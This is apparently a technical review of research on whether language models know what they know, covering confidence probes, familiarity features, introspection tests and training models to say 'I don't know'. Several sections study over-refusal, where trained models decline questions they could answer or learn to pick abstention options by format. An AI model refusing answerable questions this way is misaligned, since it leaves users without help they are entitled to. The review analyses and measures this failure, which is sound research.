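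The word "guess" can also mislead, since a single response doesn't show whether the model was guessing or is consistently wrong. To find out how well these models know their own limits, a researcher would have to ask each model the same 6,000 questions several more times, with an instruction to always answer. The researcher could then label each question as known or unknown for each model, and count how many of the questions it declined it could have answered.

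## What a model's confidence in its own knowledge tracks

A score such as AUROC measures how well a model's reports match the known/unknown labels, but not what the reports depend on. A model's report that it knows the capital of Toledo District might depend on whether it has learned the fact, on how strongly it favours one answer, or only on how often the district's name appeared in its training data. These three things usually occur together.

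### Training ten models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict how accurate they would be on a question before answering it. They then examined what the predictions followed. The questions were multiple-choice and the models answered without reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option directly instead of sampling. For each question they calculated

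accuracy = p(correct option), and

consistency = 1 − H / log M, with H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of an option, the sum includes every option, and M is the number of options. Accuracy is similar to P_Correct at a temperature of 1, but for a single prompt without exemplars. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. It uses entropy, as semantic entropy does, but reverses the scale.

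The questions came from three collections, two of which had versions with 4 and with 10 options, making five variants. Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training data for the test.

| Collection | Options | Topics used for training | Topics used for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 or 10 | 11, including law and physics | Computer science, history, philosophy |
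| MedMCQA (medicine) | 4 | 18, including surgery and psychiatry | Ophthalmology, physiology, skin |
| Generated arithmetic | 4 or 10 | 8 kinds of calculation | Multiplication by a one-digit number |

Before training, each model was asked to write down its percentage chance of being right. These percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. A probe was then added to the last layer and trained, together with a small set of extra weights in the model, to predict the original model's accuracy. On the test topics, the probe's output had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, and it beat the written percentages for every model and collection.

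The two figures differ in method as well as training, because the first comes from percentages the models wrote and the second from a probe. The untrained models also saw no worked examples, and the chat models among them received plain text instead of their usual chat format, which may have made their percentages worse. The 0.73 figure shows how well a dedicated predictor can do with the model's internal values, not what a user would see, because the trained copy can no longer answer questions.

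### High consistency with accuracy near zero

Suppose the Toledo question has four options, and three models give them these probabilities.

| Model | Punta Gorda (right) | Belmopan | Dangriga | Corozal | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

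For models A and B, H is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386 (using natural logarithms), so consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88. This value does not depend on which option is right. A few-shot test with an answer key would label the question known for A and unknown for B, but a predictor that relied on consistency would give both models the same confidence.

Training on true accuracy can still produce such a predictor. Suppose a model has many questions with one option at 0.97, and that option is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.97 when that option is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. A predictor that uses only consistency minimizes its average squared error on these questions by always predicting 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78. That is 0.19 too low when the option is right and 0.77 too high when it is wrong. The large errors remain unless the predictor can use another signal that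 distinguishes the two cases.

Yax and colleagues saw this pattern in Qwen3.5-9B after training it on MedMCQA. On the test topics, its confidence matched its accuracy when accuracy was high, but was far too high for many questions with accuracy near zero. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although accuracy on many questions did. To predict less than 25%, the probe would have had to detect that the model's top option was probably wrong. Confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The correlation with accuracy is still high because consistency and accuracy usually rise together.

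### Close to the training questions and far from them

The order was reversed in arithmetic, where Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. This is probably because the arithmetic test resembled the training questions, which included multiplication by larger numbers and addition of one-digit numbers, whereas ophthalmology has less in common with surgery. Testing each trained model on every collection supported this explanation. The last column of the table is the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models.

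| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical questions | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical questions | All collections | −0.13 |

Yax and colleagues also measured how far each test question was from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. The models learned early in training to match their confidence to consistency. Those trained on academic and medical questions learned only later how accurate they were on individual training questions, and this didn't carry over to the test topics.

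The paper calls confidence that tracks consistency a "first-person" form of metacognition, because it draws on the model's own state. Confidence that tracks accuracy is more like the "third-person" knowledge of an observer who has seen the model's past results on similar questions. Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that training on 108,000 calculations taught the trained copy to work out some answers that the original model got wrong. It could then identify those errors without any record of past results.

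The last layer of a model almost directly encodes the probabilities of the options, so a probe there could pick up consistency even if earlier layers don't represent it. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated everything with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On the academic and medical tests, confidence still tracked consistency more closely than it tracked accuracy, by about the same margin as before. In arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

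They suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from its internal state, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. That may be too pessimistic, since the probes that Tan and colleagues trained on internal values, after the model had answered, separated many consistent errors from right answers. But a probe trained on one kind of question may not work on another, and Yax and colleagues' results are a reason to test for this. They also cite earlier research in which people's confidence in what they perceived followed their own consistency more closely than their accuracy, so the weakness may not be limited to language models.

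These results all come from models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The models were small by current standards and compressed to fit on one chip. An open question about Toledo's capital has no list of options, and a model that doesn't favour any town may show this in other ways.

### What a model's stated confidence predicts

A model's stated confidence doesn't simply follow consistency either. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence in the answer, and then choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers the models later gave from those they withheld.

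Four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, took the test on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the option probabilities. The ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when models chose from labelled levels of confidence and 0.20 when they gave a number, but only 0.02 for the option probabilities. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

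This could happen even if the ratings were honest estimates of correctness. If a model withheld every answer with a low rating, the ratings would predict its decisions perfectly and correctness less well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decisions, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. Random noise that affected both the rating and the decision might produce a similar pattern. Either way, the part of a rating that goes beyond the option probabilities is poor evidence that the answer is right.

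The option probabilities also determine consistency in Yax and colleagues' formula. On these questions, then, a researcher would usually have learned more about whether a model's answer was right by measuring how strongly the model favoured it than by asking the model.

### Features that mark a name as familiar

Yax et al. and Kumaran mostly compare confidence with behaviour. Other researchers look inside the model for what makes it answer or decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso et al. (2024) did this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest.

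They found one feature that was active almost only for known subjects and another that was active almost only for unknown ones. Both worked across all four types of subject. The "unknown" feature was active for the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

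Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, then changed them in the chat model while it answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. The table gives the results for the 2-billion-parameter version.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the "unknown" feature | The model declines almost every question |
| Strengthen the "known" feature | It declines slightly less often |
| Alter the weights so that the model can't express the "unknown" feature | It declines much less often |

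The first result shows that the feature can cause a refusal, but not that it usually does, because the added signal was about twice as large as all the model's normal activity at that point. The third result is better evidence because it comes from removing something from the model's ordinary processing. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affected recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made later parts of the model pay less attention to the name, including some parts that normally retrieve facts about it. However, when asked "Are you sure you know" a certain player or film, the 2-billion-parameter model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown subjects, and strengthening the "known" feature increased this tendency only slightly. The model evidently had information about whether a subject was familiar, but hardly expressed it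 when asked.

These features concern subjects, whereas known/unknown labels concern single facts. A model can recognise Toledo District without being able to name its capital. Excluding subjects for which the model got only one fact right also made the two groups easier to separate. Ferrando and colleagues then searched for features that distinguished right from wrong answers just before the chat model responded, and the best one had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation. This feature is closer to a signal about a particular question than the subject features are, but it is considerably weaker.

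### How a familiar name can trigger a false answer

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the familiarity of a name affects whether the model answers a question, which can lead to mistakes. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks something, but a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds with an apology when asked the same about the unknown Michael Batkin.

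When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model couldn't retrieve a correct title. The model declined to answer when researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, and it declined without any intervention when asked about a less familiar researcher. This is a single example, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so these features are only part of the mechanism.

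Lindsey (2026), discussing this case in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A model might handle the Toledo question in the same way. It recognises the name "Toledo District", which suppresses its tendency to decline. It then fails to retrieve the capital but has to name some town, and Belmopan is the one most strongly associated with Belize. If that association is strong enough, the model will say "Belmopan" after every set of exemplars. The label would be "unknown", even though the model answered consistently and gave no sign of doubt.

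### Parts of the model that push towards answering or declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why a model answers even when something inside it indicates that it shouldn't. Just before the first word of the response, they compare the model's raw scores for two tokens:

margin = (score of the best token that begins an answer) − (score of the best token that begins a refusal).

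A positive margin means that the model is more likely to answer than refuse. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the best answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the best refusing one. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or refused 97.6% of the time.

The unanswerable test questions either had no settled answer or came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the information needed to answer them. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about the difference. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

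Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the parts of each model that influence the margin, by learning which parts they could switch off without losing the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. The parts they found typically made up about 5% of each model. Those that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network, and those that promote declining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying each group by up to three times its normal strength had these effects.

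| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify the parts that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify the parts that promote declining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduces one error and increases the other, much as a looser or stricter instruction does. Removing the parts that promote declining made the models switch from declining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected, and AUROC fell by only 0.03. Removing the parts that promote answering also made the models answer more often, despite their name, and lowered AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen parts. The parts that promote answering evidently carry much of the information about which questions have an answer.

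A small classifier that read each part of the circuit separately did better than the model's own margin. It chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often, and it declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32%. Some information about answerability therefore seems to be lost when the model combines the parts into one decision. But the researchers trained the classifier on questions they had labeled as answerable or not, so its success doesn't show that the model could have used this information by itself.

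The study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show what happens when a question has an answer that the model lacks. The parts of the model that detect a missing document may not detect a missing fact, such as one about Belize.

### Does a reliable signal count as self-knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what to call these signals. Ferrando and colleagues write that the features they found suggest models might have self-knowledge, because the features represent what the model can recall. They add that this may not extend beyond factual recall. On this view, a signal counts as self-knowledge if it reliably separates what the model can answer from what it can't and affects what the model does, even if the signal partly reflects familiarity. A model that declines questions it can't answer is equally useful to its users whichever signal it relies on.

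Others require privileged access, meaning the model must have information about itself that an outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a strict standard, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a method more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey prefers this standard to definitions that require only that a report be accurate and partly caused by the internal state.

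A model's correct report about itself may not be evidence of introspection. Earlier researchers found that a model could correctly report its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the report depended on the sentence's style, and a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

The same problem can arise with factual knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 45 of 50 questions about famous places and 10 of 50 about obscure ones. Someone who has never used the model could predict that it will know the answers about famous places and not the others. This prediction has an AUROC of about 0.85, as good as many of the scores for models' own reports. A model that judged only by fame would do equally well, with no access to its own state. To test whether a model uses anything besides fame,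 a researcher would have to compare questions it can and can't answer about equally famous places, where fame gives an AUROC of 0.5.

People who favour the first view could reply that the strict standard makes self-knowledge depend on how well outsiders can predict the model's successes. If someone built a better predictor, the model would lose its self-knowledge without having changed. This is a fair objection to the standard as a definition, but researchers still need to compare the model with an outsider to interpret a good score.

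### Tests of privileged access

The usual test for self-knowledge is to train two models on the same record of how one of them behaved, then check which predicts that behaviour better. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) ran a version of this test and found at most a small advantage for models predicting their own successes. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) repeated it with larger models, training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to academic questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did.

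That result alone doesn't rule out private information, because Qwen may have recognised more of Llama's mistakes by knowing more of the answers. The researchers also had the models predict success from the question alone, which makes knowing the answers less useful. Again, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. This is the most relevant evidence on factual questions, and it counts against privileged access. However, the training may have taught both models mainly which questions are hard, hiding a weaker signal that only one of them had.

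For behaviour in general, the results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how they would behave under changed conditions. Each model was only as good at predicting its own behaviour as the other model was. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanation of its own behaviour helped to predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models did, including stronger models. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning.

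These findings may be compatible. How a model will behave, including how strongly it favours "Belmopan", depends only on the model and its prompt, but whether "Belmopan" is right also depends on facts about Belize. A model could therefore have special access to its own consistency but not to its accuracy. Yax and colleagues' "first-person" signal would be an example of such access, but they didn't test whether another model could learn to predict the same consistency equally well, so "first-person" is still an interpretation of their result.

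A model could, however, have access to more than its own consistency. Whether it retrieved a stored fact or just produced a likely town is also a fact about its internal processing, and a model that could detect the difference would catch some of the errors that it makes consistently.

### Reports that depend on an internal state

Lindsey's experiments are the clearest evidence that a model can sometimes report a state that no reader could infer from the text. A model's report must meet four conditions to show introspective awareness.

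- It is accurate.
- It depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output.
- The model registers the state internally before describing it, and doesn't just put an impulse into words.

Lindsey recorded the internal activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a model, then added this activity back into the model while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency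 to agree can't explain the result.

Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and says the experiments offer only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. The experiments also use an artificial setting, and an injected thought about dust is very different from a missing fact. Even if a model can notice the injected thought, it may not make a similar check when it says "I know the capital of Toledo District". Lindsey argues that models can use separate circuits to answer questions about their knowledge without examining their own activity, and gives the recognition of familiar names as an example.

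A comparable test for factual knowledge would change whether the model can retrieve a fact without changing how familiar the subject is. Researchers could try to edit the weights so that a model still recognises Toledo District and knows other things about it, but can no longer name its capital, Punta Gorda, and then ask the model whether it knows the capital. If its confidence fell along with its accuracy, its reported confidence would depend on the fact, or on something closely tied to retrieving it. If it remained just as confident, it would have been relying on the district's name.

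## Training models to say "I don't know" with these labels

Once a developer has labelled questions as known or unknown to a model, training the model to abstain takes little extra work. The developer keeps the answers to the known questions, replaces the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the combined set. The aim is for the model to also say "I don't know" to new, unlabelled questions that it can't answer.

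### Why training on unknown answers can do harm

Training a model on the correct answers to unknown questions, instead of training it to say "I don't know", can make it less accurate on other questions. In the 2024 SliCK study, Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of PaLM 2-M only on Unknown questions. It got 37.5% of the test questions right when they stopped training at the best point, but only 25.8% after 50 passes through the data, when it had learned every training answer.

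The longer training made the model worse at questions it had answered reliably. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, and on MaybeKnown questions from 52.9% to 36.6%. Long training alone can't explain these drops, because a version trained equally long on MaybeKnown questions scored 43.2%, almost the same as its best result of 43.6%.

A simple formula summarises the effect across mixtures of known and unknown training questions:

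accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where accuracy is a percentage, k is the number of known questions whose answers the model has learned so far, as a share of the whole training set, and u is the same share for unknown questions. In a half-and-half mixture, learning all the known answers adds about 3.7 points, and learning all the unknown ones removes about 4.2.

The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. But a developer who trains a model on many tasks at once may not find a stopping point that suits them all. The harm also spread to seven relations absent from the training data, where accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the trained relations. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. The new facts may also have partly overwritten old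 ones, and we can't distinguish these two explanations from the drop in accuracy alone.

### What relabelling gains and costs

In a preliminary experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown questions and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". A model trained on the modified set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43.0% right.

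The increase from 43.0% to 61.8% is partly due to answering fewer questions, so it helps to count the results per 100 questions.

| Answers to Unknown training questions | Training stopped | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | At the best point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | After 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | At the best point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
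| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, relabelling loses about 7 right answers and avoids about 35 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, relabelling raises the total score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points. Wrong answers do at least that much harm in most serious uses, though not in a quiz without penalties. Longer training also did less harm, since accuracy on the answered questions stayed at 61.8%.

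Assuming both versions would have given the same answers, the relabelled version still answered 84% of the questions it would have got right, and only 39% of those it would have got wrong. To do this, the model must have used something about the individual subjects, though possibly only how familiar their names were. The researchers took the same share of Unknown questions from each relation, so just learning to decline birthplace questions and answer questions about capitals wouldn't have produced this difference.

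### From one answer to many

R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early version of this method. The model answers each training question once, and if it is wrong, "I don't know" replaces the correct answer as the training label. Labels based on one answer are noisy, as explained at the start. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues used ten answers per question and counted a question as unknown unless all ten were right. Later methods differ mainly in how they treat questions that a model sometimes gets right, and in whether they follow this training with reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own responses.

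### BARREL: reasoning before declining

BARREL, the 2025 method from Yang and colleagues, is for models that reason before they answer. The researchers read 50 wrong responses from each of three such models. About half showed "last-minute guessing", in which the model considers several possibilities without settling on one, then suddenly commits to an answer.

The first stage of BARREL is ordinary fine-tuning on questions labelled with the "at least once" rule. GPT-4 writes a chain of reasoning for each one. For a known question, the reasoning leads to the right answer, with a comparison to alternatives and a confirmation. For an unknown one, it covers several wrong answers, gives no good evidence for any of them and ends with an admission of ignorance. The training set for the model based on Llama 8B had 2,400 known questions and 800 unknown ones.

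In the second stage, the model answers questions and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is better than −0.5 when p is above 0.25, so the rewards favour declining only when the model is likely to be wrong at least three times in four. In general, the break-even chance is

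(reward for declining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer).

If declining earns the same reward as a wrong answer, the break-even chance is zero and the model should always guess. When Yang and colleagues tried this, the model almost never declined, even though the first stage had taught it to. When the reward for declining was too high, the model declined too often.

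The table shows the results per 100 questions, averaged over three question sets. "Ordinary reinforcement learning" rewards only right answers.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 28.1 | 71.7 | 0.2 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 52.5 | 0.3 |
| | BARREL, first stage only | 31.9 | 50.2 | 17.9 |
| | BARREL, both stages | 40.7 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
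| Qwen3-8B | None | 42.0 | 57.6 | 0.4 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 49.2 | 0.2 |
| | BARREL, first stage only | 37.7 | 47.1 | 15.2 |
| | BARREL, both stages | 50.5 | 19.6 | 29.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the fairest comparison, because it also trains the model to answer such questions. Compared with it, BARREL gave about 30 fewer wrong answers for Qwen3-8B with almost no loss of right ones, and 23 fewer for the Llama-based model with a loss of 6.5 right ones. The Qwen3 average combines different results on different kinds of questions. BARREL got more right answers than ordinary reinforcement learning on science questions (69.3% against 63.5%), but fewer on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries (26.7% against 33.8%).

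Both stages were necessary. Without the first, the Llama-based model declined to answer only about 3% of questions despite the reward for doing so, probably because it rarely declined during training and so rarely received that reward. The second stage grades responses against the answer key, so its rewards don't need known/unknown labels. Yang and colleagues still used the labels to keep two known questions for every unknown one.

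### Leaving out borderline questions

A question that a model gets right half the time is a poor example for training it either to answer or to say "I don't know". *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to remove such questions.

1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and separate them by whether the answer was right.
2. Train a probe to predict this from the model's internal values at the end of the question, before it answers.
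3. Apply the probe to the remaining training questions, and keep the 25% that lie farthest from its boundary between right and wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on these, with the correct answer where the probe predicts success and "I don't know" where it predicts failure.

Near the boundary, the probe was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The next table compares ways of choosing the training questions for Qwen3-8B. The score, out of 100, combines how well the trained model answers questions it originally got right with how well it declines to answer those it got wrong.

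| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, labelled from one answer (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only those with ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| The 25% closest to the probe's boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| The 25% farthest from it | 77.6 | 61.6 |

The gains are modest, and sampling ten answers gives almost half of them, so a developer who already has repeated-answer labels can get much of the benefit without a probe. Filtering too strictly is worse than not filtering, since keeping only 6.25% of the questions lowered the TriviaQA score to 68.1.

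Removing borderline questions can also lower accuracy. In the SliCK experiments, where no training answer was "I don't know", a model trained only on HighlyKnown questions did about 10 points worse on MaybeKnown questions than one trained on MaybeKnown questions. It may be worth testing a mixture that keeps MaybeKnown questions with their answers and uses "I don't know" only where the model always fails.

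Another option is to teach the model more about these questions. In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) use repeated answers and the model's uncertainty to sort questions into mastered, confused and missing. For confused ones, they write new training questions based on retrieved passages, to separate the ideas the model mixes up.

### Abstain-R1: declining and saying what is missing

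In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decline questions that lack a reliable answer and to explain why. One example question asks for x² + y but gives information only about x. The model should respond that it doesn't know because y is undefined.

These labels depend only on the question, so a question about the capital of Toledo District would count as answerable even if the model had never learned the answer.

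The method again starts with fine-tuning on written reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning. For an unanswerable question, the model gets a reward of 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. For an answerable one, it gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know". A model that recognises a question as answerable but doesn't know the answer therefore does better by guessing than by saying "I don't know". BARREL's rewards make "I don't know" the better choice when a guess is unlikely to be right.

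Liang and colleagues varied the reward for declining an answerable question. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Answerable questions: right | Answerable questions: declined | Unanswerable questions: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Reward of −0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Reward of −1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

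Abstain-R1 was better than the untrained model at both answering and declining. It also correctly named the missing information for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. But similar training without unanswerable questions would have produced about 10 more right answers per 100 answerable questions (last row).

### Declining questions the model could answer

The most common failure is over-refusal, where the model declines questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that training based only on whether the original answers were right cut accuracy by more than a third on both TriviaQA (from 45.05% to 28.57%) and Natural Questions (from 24.65% to 15.93%).

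One cause is that similar questions receive opposite labels. Suppose a model knows the capital of one Belizean district but not of another. If it represents the two questions almost identically, training pushes it both to answer and to decline nearly the same input. Zhu and colleagues measure this as the share of "I don't know" questions that have a very similar known question in the training set. To reduce this share, they take the questions the model usually gets wrong and relabel only those where it is least certain. This removes many conflicts but leaves out questions where the model always gives the same wrong answer, such as "Belmopan", and these may be the errors that most need correcting.

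The proportion of refusals in the training data also matters. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share of known ones. With a larger share of known questions, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) found that adding refusals can increase abstention with only a small loss of accuracy. When refusals rose from 10% to 50% of the data, Llama-3.1-8B abstained nearly 53% more, while its accuracy fell by 6.2%.

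Over-refusal can occur even when the answer is in the prompt. When An and colleagues gave a model passages containing the answers, it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly before abstention training, but only 51.5% and 55.8% after training with their two probe variants. Wrong answers fell from 28.8% to 9.2% with both variants.

A model that over-refuses typically becomes more accurate on the questions it answers but less accurate when declined questions count as misses. To measure over-refusal, a developer can set aside known questions before training and count how many the trained model declines. The developer can then ask the declined questions again with a prompt that requires an answer. If the model still can't answer them correctly, the training has damaged its recall as well as its willingness to answer.

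### Labels that go out of date

The labels describe the model before training, but training changes what it can answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the multiple-choice questions it answered most correctly and confidently. Among questions where it had given the right option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. Some increases may have been tiny, so the model didn't necessarily learn all of those answers. But an "I don't know" target can become wrong during training, and the model then learns to decline a question it could answer.

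Zhu and colleagues therefore do a trial run of this training and then relabel the questions. For the real training, they start again from the original model and leave out unknown questions whose scores improved in the trial run. Reinforcement learning largely avoids the problem because it grades the current model's responses throughout training.

The simplest check is to repeat the few-shot labelling on the trained model, using the same exemplar sets and a prompt that requires an answer. If the model now answers many "unknown" questions correctly, the developer should remove them from the refusal data and train the original model again. The developer should also check questions that have moved from known to unknown, since they may be signs of the kind of damage that Gekhman and colleagues found.

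Later training can also undo the abstention. *SEAT* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B often declined questions about facts it didn't know, but answered them assertively after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models, and found that abstention worsened after reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable results. Developers should repeat the abstention tests after every later round of training.

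### Refusals learned from topic, style or format

A model can learn to decline certain kinds of question without detecting anything about its own knowledge. The BARREL results don't rule this out. The Llama-based model declined 17% of the science questions, 23% of TriviaQA and 49% of Natural Questions. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it answered 57%, 54% and 31% of them correctly, so it declined most often where it knew least. That is sensible, but it could partly come from recognising the style of each set, since the search queries in Natural Questions look quite different from exam questions.

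Style can't explain everything, since even within Natural Questions, the BARREL model got about 41% of the questions it answered right, compared with 31% for the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which answered nearly all of them. Comparing results within each topic and question set is a good check, because a model that relied only on topic or style would do no better there than one that declined questions at random. Developers can also train on equal numbers of known and unknown questions from each topic, as in the SliCK experiment.

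Format can cause the same problem. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes adding refusals to the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. The model learned to choose an abstention option whenever there was one, whether or not the question had an answer. This became clear when "Cannot be determined" was added to easy science questions where it was never correct. Some of the smallest models chose such an option on up to 93% of questions without this training, so the original model should be tested the same way.

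### Self-knowledge or a rule for refusing?

If training taught a model to use information about its own knowledge, its refusals should remain accurate on unfamiliar topics. BARREL's results on SimpleQA and SelfAware are weak evidence of this because its two main models could answer few or none of the questions. They declined most of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a harder set not used in their training, but they could answer only about 3% of them, so a model that always declined would have looked even better. They also declined more than 96% of 500 SelfAware questions, all of which were unanswerable.

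The new question sets used by An and colleagues are more informative because their score also counts the questions that a model should answer. Their method, trained only on TriviaQA, beat R-Tuning on all three new sets with both models. The size of the scores is harder to interpret. With Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, the method scored 94.8 for declining unknown questions but only 18.4 for answering known ones. A model that knew 5% of the answers would score about 97 for declining unknown questions if it declined everything.

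*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) independently tests Abstain-R1. Its 1,000 questions are about the video game Minecraft, and 300 of them concern features added after March 2025, such as copper horse armour. The models could consult five passages from an older version of a Minecraft wiki, which describe other kinds of armour but not copper. The right response is to admit that the information is missing, and claiming that the item doesn't exist counts as a mistake.

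| Model | Prompt | Unanswerable questions: correctly declined | Answerable questions: attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 3B | Standard | 35.7% | Not reported separately |
| Original Qwen2.5 3B | Abstain-R1's | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Abstain-R1 | Abstain-R1's | 87.7% | 73.1% |

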